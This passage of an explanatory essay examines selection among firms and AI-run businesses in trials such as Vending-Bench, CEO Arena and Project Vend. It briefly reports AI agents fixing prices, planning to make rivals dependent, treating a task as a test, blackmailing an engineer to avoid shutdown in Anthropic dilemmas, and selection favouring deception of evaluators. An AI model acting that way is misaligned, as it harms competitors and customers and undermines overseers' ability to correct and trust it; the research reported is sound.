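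When each firm drew its luck once and kept it for life, the share of skilled firms rose throughout if luck was normally distributed. If luck followed a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the share rose at first but then fell back to nearly 50%. Surviving many rounds eventually required extreme performance, which only extreme luck could provide, whether or not a firm was skilled. When firms drew new luck every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions.

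Yearly growth resembles the case where luck is drawn afresh each period, because one year's growth is a poor predictor of the next. Firm size instead accumulates the luck of every earlier year. Denrell and colleagues also simulated performance that accumulated shocks in this way, and the share of skilled firms eventually declined if enough firms closed each period. Selection on current growth should therefore work even with heavy tails, but selection on size, for instance when banks rescue the largest firms or business schools hold them up as models, is more likely to preserve the results of old luck.

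### Winners who took more risk

If extreme growth is mostly luck, the fastest-growing firms are also poor evidence about which traits cause growth. Suppose half of firms are growth-seekers that average 0.02 above the industry, the other half average 0.02 below it, and both types have noise of 0.25. If the noise is normal, the faster a firm grew, the more likely it is to be a growth-seeker. A firm that grew by 1.0, or nearly threefold, has a 65% chance of being one. With Laplace noise the chance never exceeds 56%, however fast the firm grew. With Cauchy noise it falls back towards 50% at the most extreme growth rates, because growth that large is almost equally likely for both types.

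Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that extreme performance can be a poor sign of skill for this reason. The problem is greater when firms differ in how much risk they take. Suppose growth-seekers have average growth of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.20, while an equal number of risk-takers have average growth of zero and a standard deviation of 0.40. If both follow Laplace distributions, about 0.4% of growth-seekers double in a year, compared with 4.3% of risk-takers. Ten out of eleven firms that doubled would be risk-takers, although risk-takers grow more slowly on average. Someone who studied only these winners would probably credit their boldness, and would overlook the equally bold firms that collapsed.

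Risk-taking does not only look successful. It can spread by selection, because a type's share of total size depends on its average growth factor and not on its average logarithmic growth. A firm that doubles gains more than a firm of the same size loses by halving. If growth is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average growth factor is

E(F) = exp(m + σ²/2)

For the growth-seekers the exponent is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and for the risk-takers it is 0 + 0.08 = 0.08. After 25 years, the total size of the growth-seekers has grown 2.7-fold on average, and that of the risk-takers 7.4-fold. The typical growth-seeker is 1.6 times as large as when it started, but the typical risk-taker is no larger, and a few huge firms account for most of the risk-takers' total size.

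This advantage depends on firms surviving their bad years. Denrell and colleagues cite earlier work in which selection removed practices with high average performance because their results were highly variable. A firm that halves in size may be unable to pay its debts, and so never get the chance to double later. Selection for survival therefore tends to work against risk, even though selection for size tends to favour it. Among large surviving firms, the two effects are easy to confuse with selection for growth-seeking, since a firm that wants to become very large has reason to take more risk.

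### How strongly markets select for productivity

Researchers have studied selection among firms mostly by looking at productivity, which accounts record and ambition surveys do not. Many theories predict that more productive firms take business from less productive ones. A common version is the replicator equation, in which each firm's market share changes according to how far its productivity lies above or below the industry average:

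Δs = f(π − Π̄) · s

Here s is the firm's market share, π its productivity, Π̄ the industry average, and f a function that increases with the gap.

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues tested this on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They first divided the growth of each industry's output per worker into improvements within firms and shifts of employment between them, a calculation closely related to the Price equation. In the median industry, shifts towards more productive firms contributed 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from changes within firms.

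Employment shares may hide some selection, because a firm that becomes more productive by cutting staff loses share. Dosi and colleagues therefore also studied sales growth, using the regression

g(t) = a + b(t) + β₀π(t) + β₁π(t−1) + firm averages of π + c + ε(t)

where π is the logarithm of labour productivity, b(t) captures the common influences of each year and c stands for lasting features of the firm that productivity does not capture. In the median industry, all the productivity terms together explained 19% of the variance of growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in the United Kingdom. An earlier study of French and Italian firms, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues' *Corporate performances and market selection*, had found only 3% to 5%, but its method left out differences in firms' average productivity.

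A lasting lead in productivity seems to make a firm larger once, but not to make it keep growing faster. The coefficient on current productivity, β₀, was typically about 0.2, and the coefficient on the previous year's productivity, β₁, was about −0.2. A firm that becomes 10% more productive thus sells about 2% more that year. If it stays 10% more productive, the two effects cancel from the next year on, and the higher productivity adds nothing more to its growth. When Dosi and colleagues separated the level of productivity from its change, the change accounted for almost all the explained variance in growth.

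Even the effect of productivity changes on growth may be overstated. Labour productivity is value added per worker, so a surge in orders raises both sales and measured productivity if the firm does not hire at once. Dosi and colleagues found no sign that past growth raises productivity, but that test does not rule out an effect within the same year. They argue that such biases only strengthen their conclusion that selection is weak. Averaging growth and productivity over several years, which reduces temporary effects, lowered the explained share to about 10% in France and the United Kingdom and 15% in Germany, but left it at about 15% in the United States.

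A trait that explains 0.6% of yearly growth can spread reliably among a thousand firms, so a low explained share does not by itself show that selection is ineffective. The near-zero effect of productivity levels is stronger evidence against selection, because selection lasts only if a persistent trait keeps adding to growth. But an effect as small as 0.6% would also look close to zero in these regressions, so they rule out strong selection for efficient firms but leave slow selection possible.

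Dosi and colleagues suggest that competition may be stronger than it appears. Industries contain separate submarkets, and the Fiat 500 does not compete with the Audi A4 or a Ferrari. Comparing productivity across all car makers could hide selection within each submarket, where a firm that improves still wins customers from direct rivals. They note that testing this would require more detailed product data.

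Andersen and Holm object that selection may act on particular routines, while studies measure whole firms, which contain both good and bad routines. They add that firms often improve because they fear losing customers, so some of the change within firms is an indirect result of selection. This is plausible, but it makes selection harder to measure, because the same improvement could come from learning unrelated to competition.

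Differences in how much firms seek growth may also explain why productivity predicts growth so poorly. Dosi and colleagues suggest that some firms are "satisficing", meaning that they stop once they reach a good enough result. An efficient firm whose owners are satisfied can take its advantage as profit and let less efficient rivals that are keener to grow gain market share. In the earlier French and Italian study, differences in efficiency led to lasting differences in profitability but were much more weakly linked to growth.

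The Italian firms that Coad and colleagues studied partly fit this account. Productivity growth was associated with later profit growth but hardly with later growth in sales or employment, and profit growth had little effect on later hiring. Employment growth tended to come before sales growth. Decisions to expand may therefore matter more than the profits that, in theories of selection, fund expansion. But a firm may also hire to fill orders it already has, which will appear in next year's sales, so the sequence does not show that the desire to grow came first.

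## How steady are businesses run by AI agents in trials?

Researchers can restart a simulated business from the same point, with the same AI agent in charge, and see how much the results vary. A real firm has only one history, so its accounts cannot show how it would have done with different luck.

These trials concern AI-run organizations, in which AI agents make most operating and strategic decisions. Retailers that use AI to set prices and companies that sell AI models don't qualify, so their growth is not evidence here. The trials measure how well agents earn money and, through repeated runs, how consistently. This is different from a tendency to expand, since an agent can earn steady profits from one small shop or expand at a loss.

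### One vending machine, many runs

The best-known trial is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. Each model received $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent looked up products on the web, ordered them by email and instructed a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

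Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days.

Most failures began with a small mistake. An agent would assume on the morning an order was due that it had already arrived, and would then fail to stock the machine because the goods came later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Running out of memory does not explain these breakdowns, because the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its sales stopped.

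The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its published results include these averages over five runs.

| Model | Final bank balance | ± | ± as a share of the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% |
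| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | 5% |

If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, a typical run ended 5% to 19% away from its model's average. If they are standard errors of the five-run average, the spread is √5 times as large, or 11% to 42%. Every run starts with $500, so these percentages also approximate the standard deviation of a model's yearly log growth in money. They are the same order of magnitude as the 0.234 for sales growth among French manufacturers, but that figure covers thousands of different firms in real markets, while each percentage here covers one model repeating the same job.

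Five runs are too few to detect heavy tails, because no result among five can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. The 31-fold rise in GPT-6 Astra's money is also not comparable to a firm's growth, because it mostly reflects the small starting sum.

Skill has improved quickly but not steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. But Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than Opus 5. In November 2026 the newer Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), its reasoning described the task as a possible test, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Even the best models remain far below what a strong human strategy could earn in a year, which Andon Labs puts at about $63,000 in an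 estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

### Larger simulated businesses

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run an online shop that sells to businesses abroad. The agents had more than 60 tools for tasks such as finding suppliers, setting prices, advertising and answering customers. Each model did ten runs, and average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Slightly more than half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in all ten.

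Pan and colleagues report a reliability of 0.944 for the ten-run averages, which means that lasting differences between models account for 94.4% of the variance in those averages. The share for a single run follows from a standard formula, where R is the reliability of an average over k runs:

r = R / [k − (k − 1)R] = 0.944 / (10 − 9 × 0.944) ≈ 0.63

About 63% of the variation in single-run results therefore comes from differences between the models running the shop, and the other 37% from differences between runs of the same model. Among the British firms studied by Geroski and colleagues, differences between firms accounted for 17% of the variation in growth and more than 90% of the variation in profitability.

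The comparison overstates the agents' consistency. Every run took place under the same market conditions, so no shop opened in a worse market than another. The sample also included both very weak and very strong models, which raises the share of variation due to differences between models.

Strong models kept reinvesting what they earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cumulative spending came to 199% of its starting capital, while Qwen 3.7 Max spent only 22%. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country despite different shipping costs and tariffs, and sold 98 of 142 orders below cost. MiniMax also averaged $51,750 in fines for trading without the required approvals. A business could survive a bad start. One GPT-5.5 run had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, but the agent sold off slow-moving goods, stopped advertising and kept the business going.

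The trial most like an industry is *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026). Eight identical companies, each with $500,000 in cash, competed for the same customers for 500 simulated days. Each company's agent could change its prices, stock, marketing, research and capacity every seven days. Eight models and a fixed set of rules took part in 27 markets, which gave 24 results for each of the nine.

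| Decision-maker | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Two thirds of the companies lost money. Yan and colleagues then repeated one set of nine markets twice with the same simulated economic conditions. Ranking the models by their average over all three rounds gave the same order as in the table, but some models swapped places in individual rounds, and Qwen's small average profit became a loss in at least one. A model's effect on particular rivals was much less repeatable. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation across repeats for only 4 of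 the 56 pairs of models.

Other simulations cover different types of business and run for different lengths of time. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each run online stores for five separate 365-day periods, starting with ¥100,000. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts 11 models in charge of the finances of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash for up to 11 simulated years, five times each. *AutoVend* (2026) tests five models on a network of vending machines, and four of them do worse than a simple restocking rule.

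### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent lost money and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

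In a second phase, the shop had newer models, better software for tracking customers and additional machines, including some in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The models and the tools changed together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

The outcome also depends on the customers. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running their newsroom's machine to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

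In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an AI agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and told the agent to make a profit while spending less than $100,000. Luna stocked the shop and hired staff but scheduled nobody for opening day. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

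People still do much of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time shop workers and guarantees their pay. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults a human board when it gets stuck.

Andon Labs also put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. During the first week of stocking up, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The café lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before OpenAI's GPT took over, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

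None of these shops can start again under the same conditions, so they can't be used to measure how much results vary from run to run. A poor result may reflect the agent, the location or the idea for the shop.

### Do the agents choose to expand?

Profit was the usual goal. The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is instructed to "maximize profits and your bank account balance", and the one in Project Vend to "generate profits" (quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*). In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI-run firms trade with one another for 90 days, and each aims to maximize its net income. *E-Commerce Bench* comes closest to rewarding growth itself, because its score is final assets divided by starting assets. An agent that expands under such goals may just be following them, so its expansion is not evidence that it would seek growth without them.

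In two of the most striking cases of expansion, AI agents used or planned methods that nobody had told them to use but that served their profit goal. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 moved into wholesaling and offered rival vending operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In a third case, Project Vend expanded to more cities because Anthropic's staff there wanted machines, not because the agent had decided to grow.

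In an early experiment, Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee for GPT-4o mini, a small model. The model did not sell more, and often just waited for the next day. This weak, outdated model is a poor guide to current agents, but the result shows that telling an agent to run a business does not by itself make the business grow.

Models given the same task differ in how much they expand. In *CEO Arena*, GPT-5.6 Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity, then cut back as demand weakened, while GPT-6 Astra repeatedly trimmed stock and unused capacity. Both made money. These could be lasting differences in how the models pursue profit, but the trial did not measure whether either valued size for its own sake.

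The trials also show that a trait can persist across runs of one model but disappear in the next version. In all six of its competitive Vending-Bench games, Opus 5 either proposed fixing prices or agreed to do so. Opus 5.5 weighed the idea roughly thirty times but decided against it each time. If the same were true of growth-seeking, repeated runs of one model would make it look more durable than it is.

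A better test, which none of these trials ran, would be to give agents spare money, tell them to keep the business at its present size, and see whether they expand it anyway.

### What is missing for a comparison with ordinary firms

None of these trials tracks the growth rates of many AI-run organizations over successive years. *CEO Arena* comes closest, but its 216 results come from only nine decision-makers. Its companies all start at the same size, so it cannot show whether growth depends on initial size. Companies can go bankrupt, but no new ones replace them.

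The simulations limit how much an agent can spend, but they lack real customers and competitors. The real shops have both, but they can stay open at a loss as long as Andon Labs or Anthropic is willing to pay for the experiment. Their owners also decide when to open a new branch or replace the model in charge, so the shops' entry, exit and growth partly reflect the owners' research plans.

Researchers could still calculate some growth rates from the simulations' records. Dividing *CEO Arena*'s 500 days into five equal periods would give four for each surviving company. If they measured these from each company's own average, the short-record bias described earlier would give independent growth an apparent autocorrelation of −0.33. The simulated lender's 11 years would give up to ten yearly growth rates per run and reduce this bias to −0.11. But any persistence or heavy tails in such data would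 partly reflect how the designers had programmed demand, costs and shocks.

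## Would growth-seeking spread among AI-run organizations?

The case that growth-seeking would spread among AI-run organizations rests less on trials than on two broader arguments about AI and competition.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may shape future AI systems more than their makers' intentions do. He expects AI agents to meet the usual conditions for selection, because companies will adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy rivals' more capable designs. Selection would then favour selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. For example, some companies might replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents would have more options and so tend to outperform more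 scrupulous ones.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from institutions rather than evolution. People steer the economy deliberately, through what they buy and whom they work for, but also because the economy needs their labour. If AI replaces that labour, companies can prosper without serving people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms this way, since firms that insist on close human oversight will make slower and worse decisions than those that hand control to AI. They also expect investors to prefer firms that can add workers for the price of computing power. The argument assumes that AI keeps progressing without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out about such scenarios in general.

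Neither argument is specifically about growth-seeking, so applying them here also requires assuming that wanting to grow makes an organization grow. The evidence on ordinary firms is relevant to only some of the premises.

| Premise | Evidence from ordinary firms |
|---|---|
| Organizations differ in how much they seek growth | Human founders clearly do |
| They keep the trait or pass it on | Managers' ambition is fairly stable over a few years; nobody has followed it for decades |
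| The trait makes them grow faster | Probably, but intentions account for only about 1% to 9% of the variation in later growth |
| Competition outweighs what owners and developers want | Doubtful, since markets select only weakly even for productivity |
| Firms that hand control to AI displace the rest | Doubtful if the advantage comes once, because a lasting lead in productivity seems to raise a firm's size only once |
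| Investors favour firms that can copy their workers | None |
| An economy that doesn't need human labour stops serving people | None |

The doubts about displacement are weaker than they look, because firms that use AI could gain an advantage with each new model, and changes in productivity do predict growth. The gap between these firms and others could also be far larger than any in the European and American data.

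### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI to domesticated animals, which breeders can select for docility. If people choose which AI systems to copy, even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish ones. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), AI systems are selected for usefulness to their users, which makes them submissive rather than dominant.

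A firm increases its share of the economy by growing, but a model spreads when more customers choose it. Most of the founders in Hurst and Pugsley's survey did not want the largest possible business. A model that helped such owners keep their businesses small might win more customers than one that kept trying to expand them, even though the firms it ran would grow more slowly.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers even systems that evolve prompts and models domesticated if people set the benchmarks. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks it is further away. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer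 that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

AI-run firms could easily fall between the two categories. An owner who closes unprofitable shops and copies profitable ones selects for profit, not for any attitude to size. If growth-seeking agents happen to earn more, the owner will spread growth-seeking without meaning to.

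Owners may also unintentionally select for deception. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, so directed changes replace random mutations. In this model, fitness does not necessarily rise over time without further assumptions. If deceiving human evaluators increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, selection favours both ability and deception. Owners who copy whichever agents report the fastest growth could therefore end up with agents that inflate their reports, for instance by selling on easy credit to customers who will never pay.

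### What exact copying changes

Human firms can lose their ambition when founders retire. An AI-run organization can keep its objective in a written instruction that stays the same until someone edits it. It can also make exact copies of that instruction, its procedures and its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems, unlike organisms, can pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

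The durability of traits could matter more than anything else on this list. In the earlier calculation, selection could raise a trait eleven times as far if firms kept 99% of their deviation from the norm each year instead of 90%. Written objectives and exact copies could plausibly raise retention by that much.

Cheap copying also lets owners replace failures with successes. Suppose someone owns 1,000 AI-run firms of equal size, and each year closes the slowest-growing tenth and replaces them with equal-sized copies of the fastest-growing tenth. If growth has normally distributed noise of 0.25, its correlation with the trait is about 0.08. The fastest tenth are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean for growth, but only 0.14 above it for the trait (0.08 × 1.755). The slowest tenth are equally far below. Replacing one group with the other raises the average trait each year by

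0.1 × (0.14 + 0.14) = 0.028

This adds to the 0.02 from differences in growth, so copying more than doubles the speed of selection. Heavy-tailed noise would make copying somewhat less effective, because the winners' success would depend more on luck.

Faster cycles increase the gain from copying, but less than proportionally. Hendrycks points out that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But if the owner replaces a tenth of the firms every quarter, each decision relies on only three months of growth. The trait's effect over a quarter is 0.005, a quarter of the yearly figure, while the noise is 0.125, half the yearly figure. The correlation therefore falls to 0.04, and each round adds only 0.014. Four rounds add 0.056 over the year, which is twice the gain from replacing firms once a year, with four times as many replacements.

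Agents also cannot speed up their customers. They can revise prices every minute, but demand, contracts and capital often still arrive in large pieces. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms bids for one big contract a year, and seeking growth raises a firm's chance of winning from 10% to 12%. If half the firms seek growth, they win 60 contracts a year on average and the other half win 50. The yearly difference has a standard deviation of about 10, so the growth-seekers win more contracts in only about five years out of six.

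Founding many organizations cheaply helps selection only if they differ, because selection among exact copies can't make any trait more common. New firms are also usually small, which makes their growth especially noisy.

### An experiment with evolving instructions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed selection acting on system prompts, the standing written instructions an agent receives. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for submitting an answer. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and received no feedback.

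In one version of the market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In another, wrong answers carried no penalty but agents lost one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a control with no selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have made prompts more careful. The fall in the token market is therefore more convincing evidence of selection, because it went against any such tendency.

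In the token market, accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, not because the market rewarded inaccuracy. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82. Growth-seeking could spread the same way, as part of instructions that succeed for some other reason.

Selection in this market was much stronger than the studies of ambition suggest. An agent that starts with 1,000 units and writes 309 tokens a round, the initial average, loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth, while one that writes fewer than 100 tokens never goes bankrupt. The experiment shows that instructions can evolve when they largely determine which agents survive, but not that selection would act on a trait that explains 1% of growth.

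Luck also matters in a population of 20. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. If that founder's prompt had contained an instruction to expand, the instruction could have spread without contributing to the founder's success.

### When firms share their luck

Firms that use the same model are likely to share some of its failures. Lo and Zhao (2026) model such failures mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In normal times, helping humans slows an AI system's reproduction. But if a fault strikes every system in a lineage, and people prefer to restore the helpful ones, helping works like insurance and can spread. This requires people to recognise helpful systems accurately, and the advantage disappears if the systems can recover by themselves.

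Restraint could spread among AI-run firms by the same mechanism. If owners and lenders were more willing to rescue firms that had kept to their budgets, a lineage of cautious firms would grow somewhat less in good years but survive more bad ones.

Shared luck also changes the prospects of high-risk strategies. If all the risk-takers succeed or fail together, a few huge winners can no longer make up for the rest. Suppose a fraction ρ of the variance of growth is common to all firms of one type. In a large population, the type's total size then typically grows each year, in logarithms, by

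m + (1 − ρ)σ²/2

where m is the average growth rate of its firms and σ the standard deviation. In the earlier example, which assumed independent luck, risk-takers' total size grew by 0.08 a year and growth-seekers' by 0.04. With completely shared luck, only the averages remain, zero and 0.02, so growth-seekers win. The two are level when two thirds of the variance is shared. Firms on one model would still have different customers, locations and suppliers, so they may well share less than this. In that case, selection would favour the gamblers over the steady growth-seekers.

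### Do trained dispositions last?

Growth-seeking could build up in the models themselves only if it held across different businesses and survived updates. No study has tested whether it does, but Anthropic has tested how far other trained dispositions carry over.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users facing dilemmas of their own, reduced it to about 1%. The advice training also improved behaviour on a broader audit, but training on the similar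 dilemmas did not improve it on separate audits.

A disposition trained as a habit in one setting may therefore be limited to that setting, while one the model learns as a principle may appear in more settings. An agent trained to hit sales targets in online shops might not try to expand a clinic, but an agent trained on stories and arguments about the value of building large companies might try to expand anything it ran. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

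Even then, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this holds more widely, a firm that gives its agent a new name and role could weaken whatever disposition the developer trained into the model.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that attempts to shape Claude's character have a poor record in general and often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An owner who reads an agent's stated reasons may therefore not notice that it has begun to favour expansion.

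Updating a model can remove a trait, as when Claude Opus 5.5 refused the price-fixing that Opus 5 had practised, but some traits survive. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three "hereditary traits" in Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date. Two came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training examples. Removing the prompts involved did not remove these traits, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. A developer that uses each model to train the next could therefore pass on growth-seeking without selecting for it or knowing about it.

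### A thousand firms and five models

Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms of equal size use five models, with 200 firms on each. All the numbers here are hypothetical. One standard deviation of growth-seeking adds 0.02 to yearly growth, as before. Each firm's growth has independent noise of 0.25, and each model adds a shock, with a standard deviation of 0.05, shared by all the firms using it.

If the trait belongs to each firm's own instructions, every model has both keen and reluctant firms among its users. The model's shocks hit both kinds alike and mostly cancel out. The random yearly shift in the average trait has a standard deviation of

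√(0.25²/1,000 + 0.05²/1,000) ≈ 0.008

If the trait belongs to the model, all 200 of its users have the same trait and receive the same shock. With the same overall variance in the trait, the random shift is

√(0.25²/1,000 + 0.05²/5) ≈ 0.024

| | Trait in each firm's instructions | Trait in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Different values of the trait | 1,000 | 5 |
| Expected yearly shift from selection | 0.02 | 0.02 |
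| Random yearly shift | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Chance that the average has risen after 1 year | 99% | 80% |
| After 10 years without updates | Nearly 100% | More than 99% |
| Random shift if developers replace all five models | None, if instructions keep their effect | 0.45 |

If the trait belongs to the model, adding firms would hardly reduce the random shift. With a million firms it would still be 0.022, because there would still be only five shocks.

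Selection would still prevail within a decade if the models stayed the same, but developers replace them much sooner. If the five new models are not expected to be more or less growth-seeking, and their traits are unrelated to those of the old ones, their average is a random draw with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, which is as large as the effect of 22 years of selection. If the new models inherit part of the trait from older models used to train them, some of the effect of selection survives.

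Selection among models is also limited to the five models' levels of growth-seeking. If these levels are evenly spaced from 1.41 standard deviations below the average to 1.41 above it, firms using the most growth-seeking model would take about 46 years to go from a fifth of total firm size to half.

Owners could speed this up by switching models. But if they all moved to the model whose users had grown fastest the year before, they would pick the most growth-seeking one only about 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

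Growth-seeking is therefore more likely to build up through selection if it is written into firms' instructions. A model update doesn't change those instructions, although the new model may act on them differently. If told to grow by 20%, one model might open branches and another might cut prices. If the update affects all firms using the model equally, those that sought growth more strongly than others will still do so, and selection can continue.

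The example depends on the effect of 0.02, which comes from studies of human managers. The effect might be larger for an agent that follows its instructions more single-mindedly than a person does. If the effect were 0.10, selection would raise the average by one standard deviation in ten years instead of fifty.

### Growth-seeking by design

Growth-seeking could become common without selection. An owner can add "double revenue every year" to the instructions of a thousand firms in an afternoon. If one of the five developers made its model one standard deviation more growth-seeking, the average across firms would immediately rise by 0.2 standard deviations, as much as selection would raise it in ten years.

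Developers have some of the tools to do this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. The tools are not fully reliable, though. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour much more broadly. They reproduced the result on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

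Much of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could work through deliberate choices by investors and owners. Investors who expect AI-run rivals to expand may demand growth targets long before any firm content with its size has failed. If every owner complies, all firms become more growth-seeking, even if seeking growth has no effect on which of them grow.

The Price equation can separate selection from owners' edits, because it counts the edits as changes within firms. This could be much easier to measure among AI-run organizations than among human firms, because AI-run organizations can record every version of their instructions and the date of each change. The distinction is less clear when owners copy other firms. An owner who adopts the instructions of last year's fastest-growing firm chooses deliberately, but the market's results, including luck, determine which instructions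 the owner copies.

Owners and governments can also remove growth-seeking, for example by capping a firm's size or forbidding it to borrow for expansion. Lo and Zhao warn that strict control can fail if evaluation is imperfect, because it may reward systems that only appear to comply. In their model, behaviour established through control can also erode once the restrictions end. That erosion would be slow if growth-seeking adds only 0.02 to yearly growth. Even if owners also copied the fastest-growing tenth of firms each year, selection would take about 20 years to raise average growth-seeking by one standard deviation.
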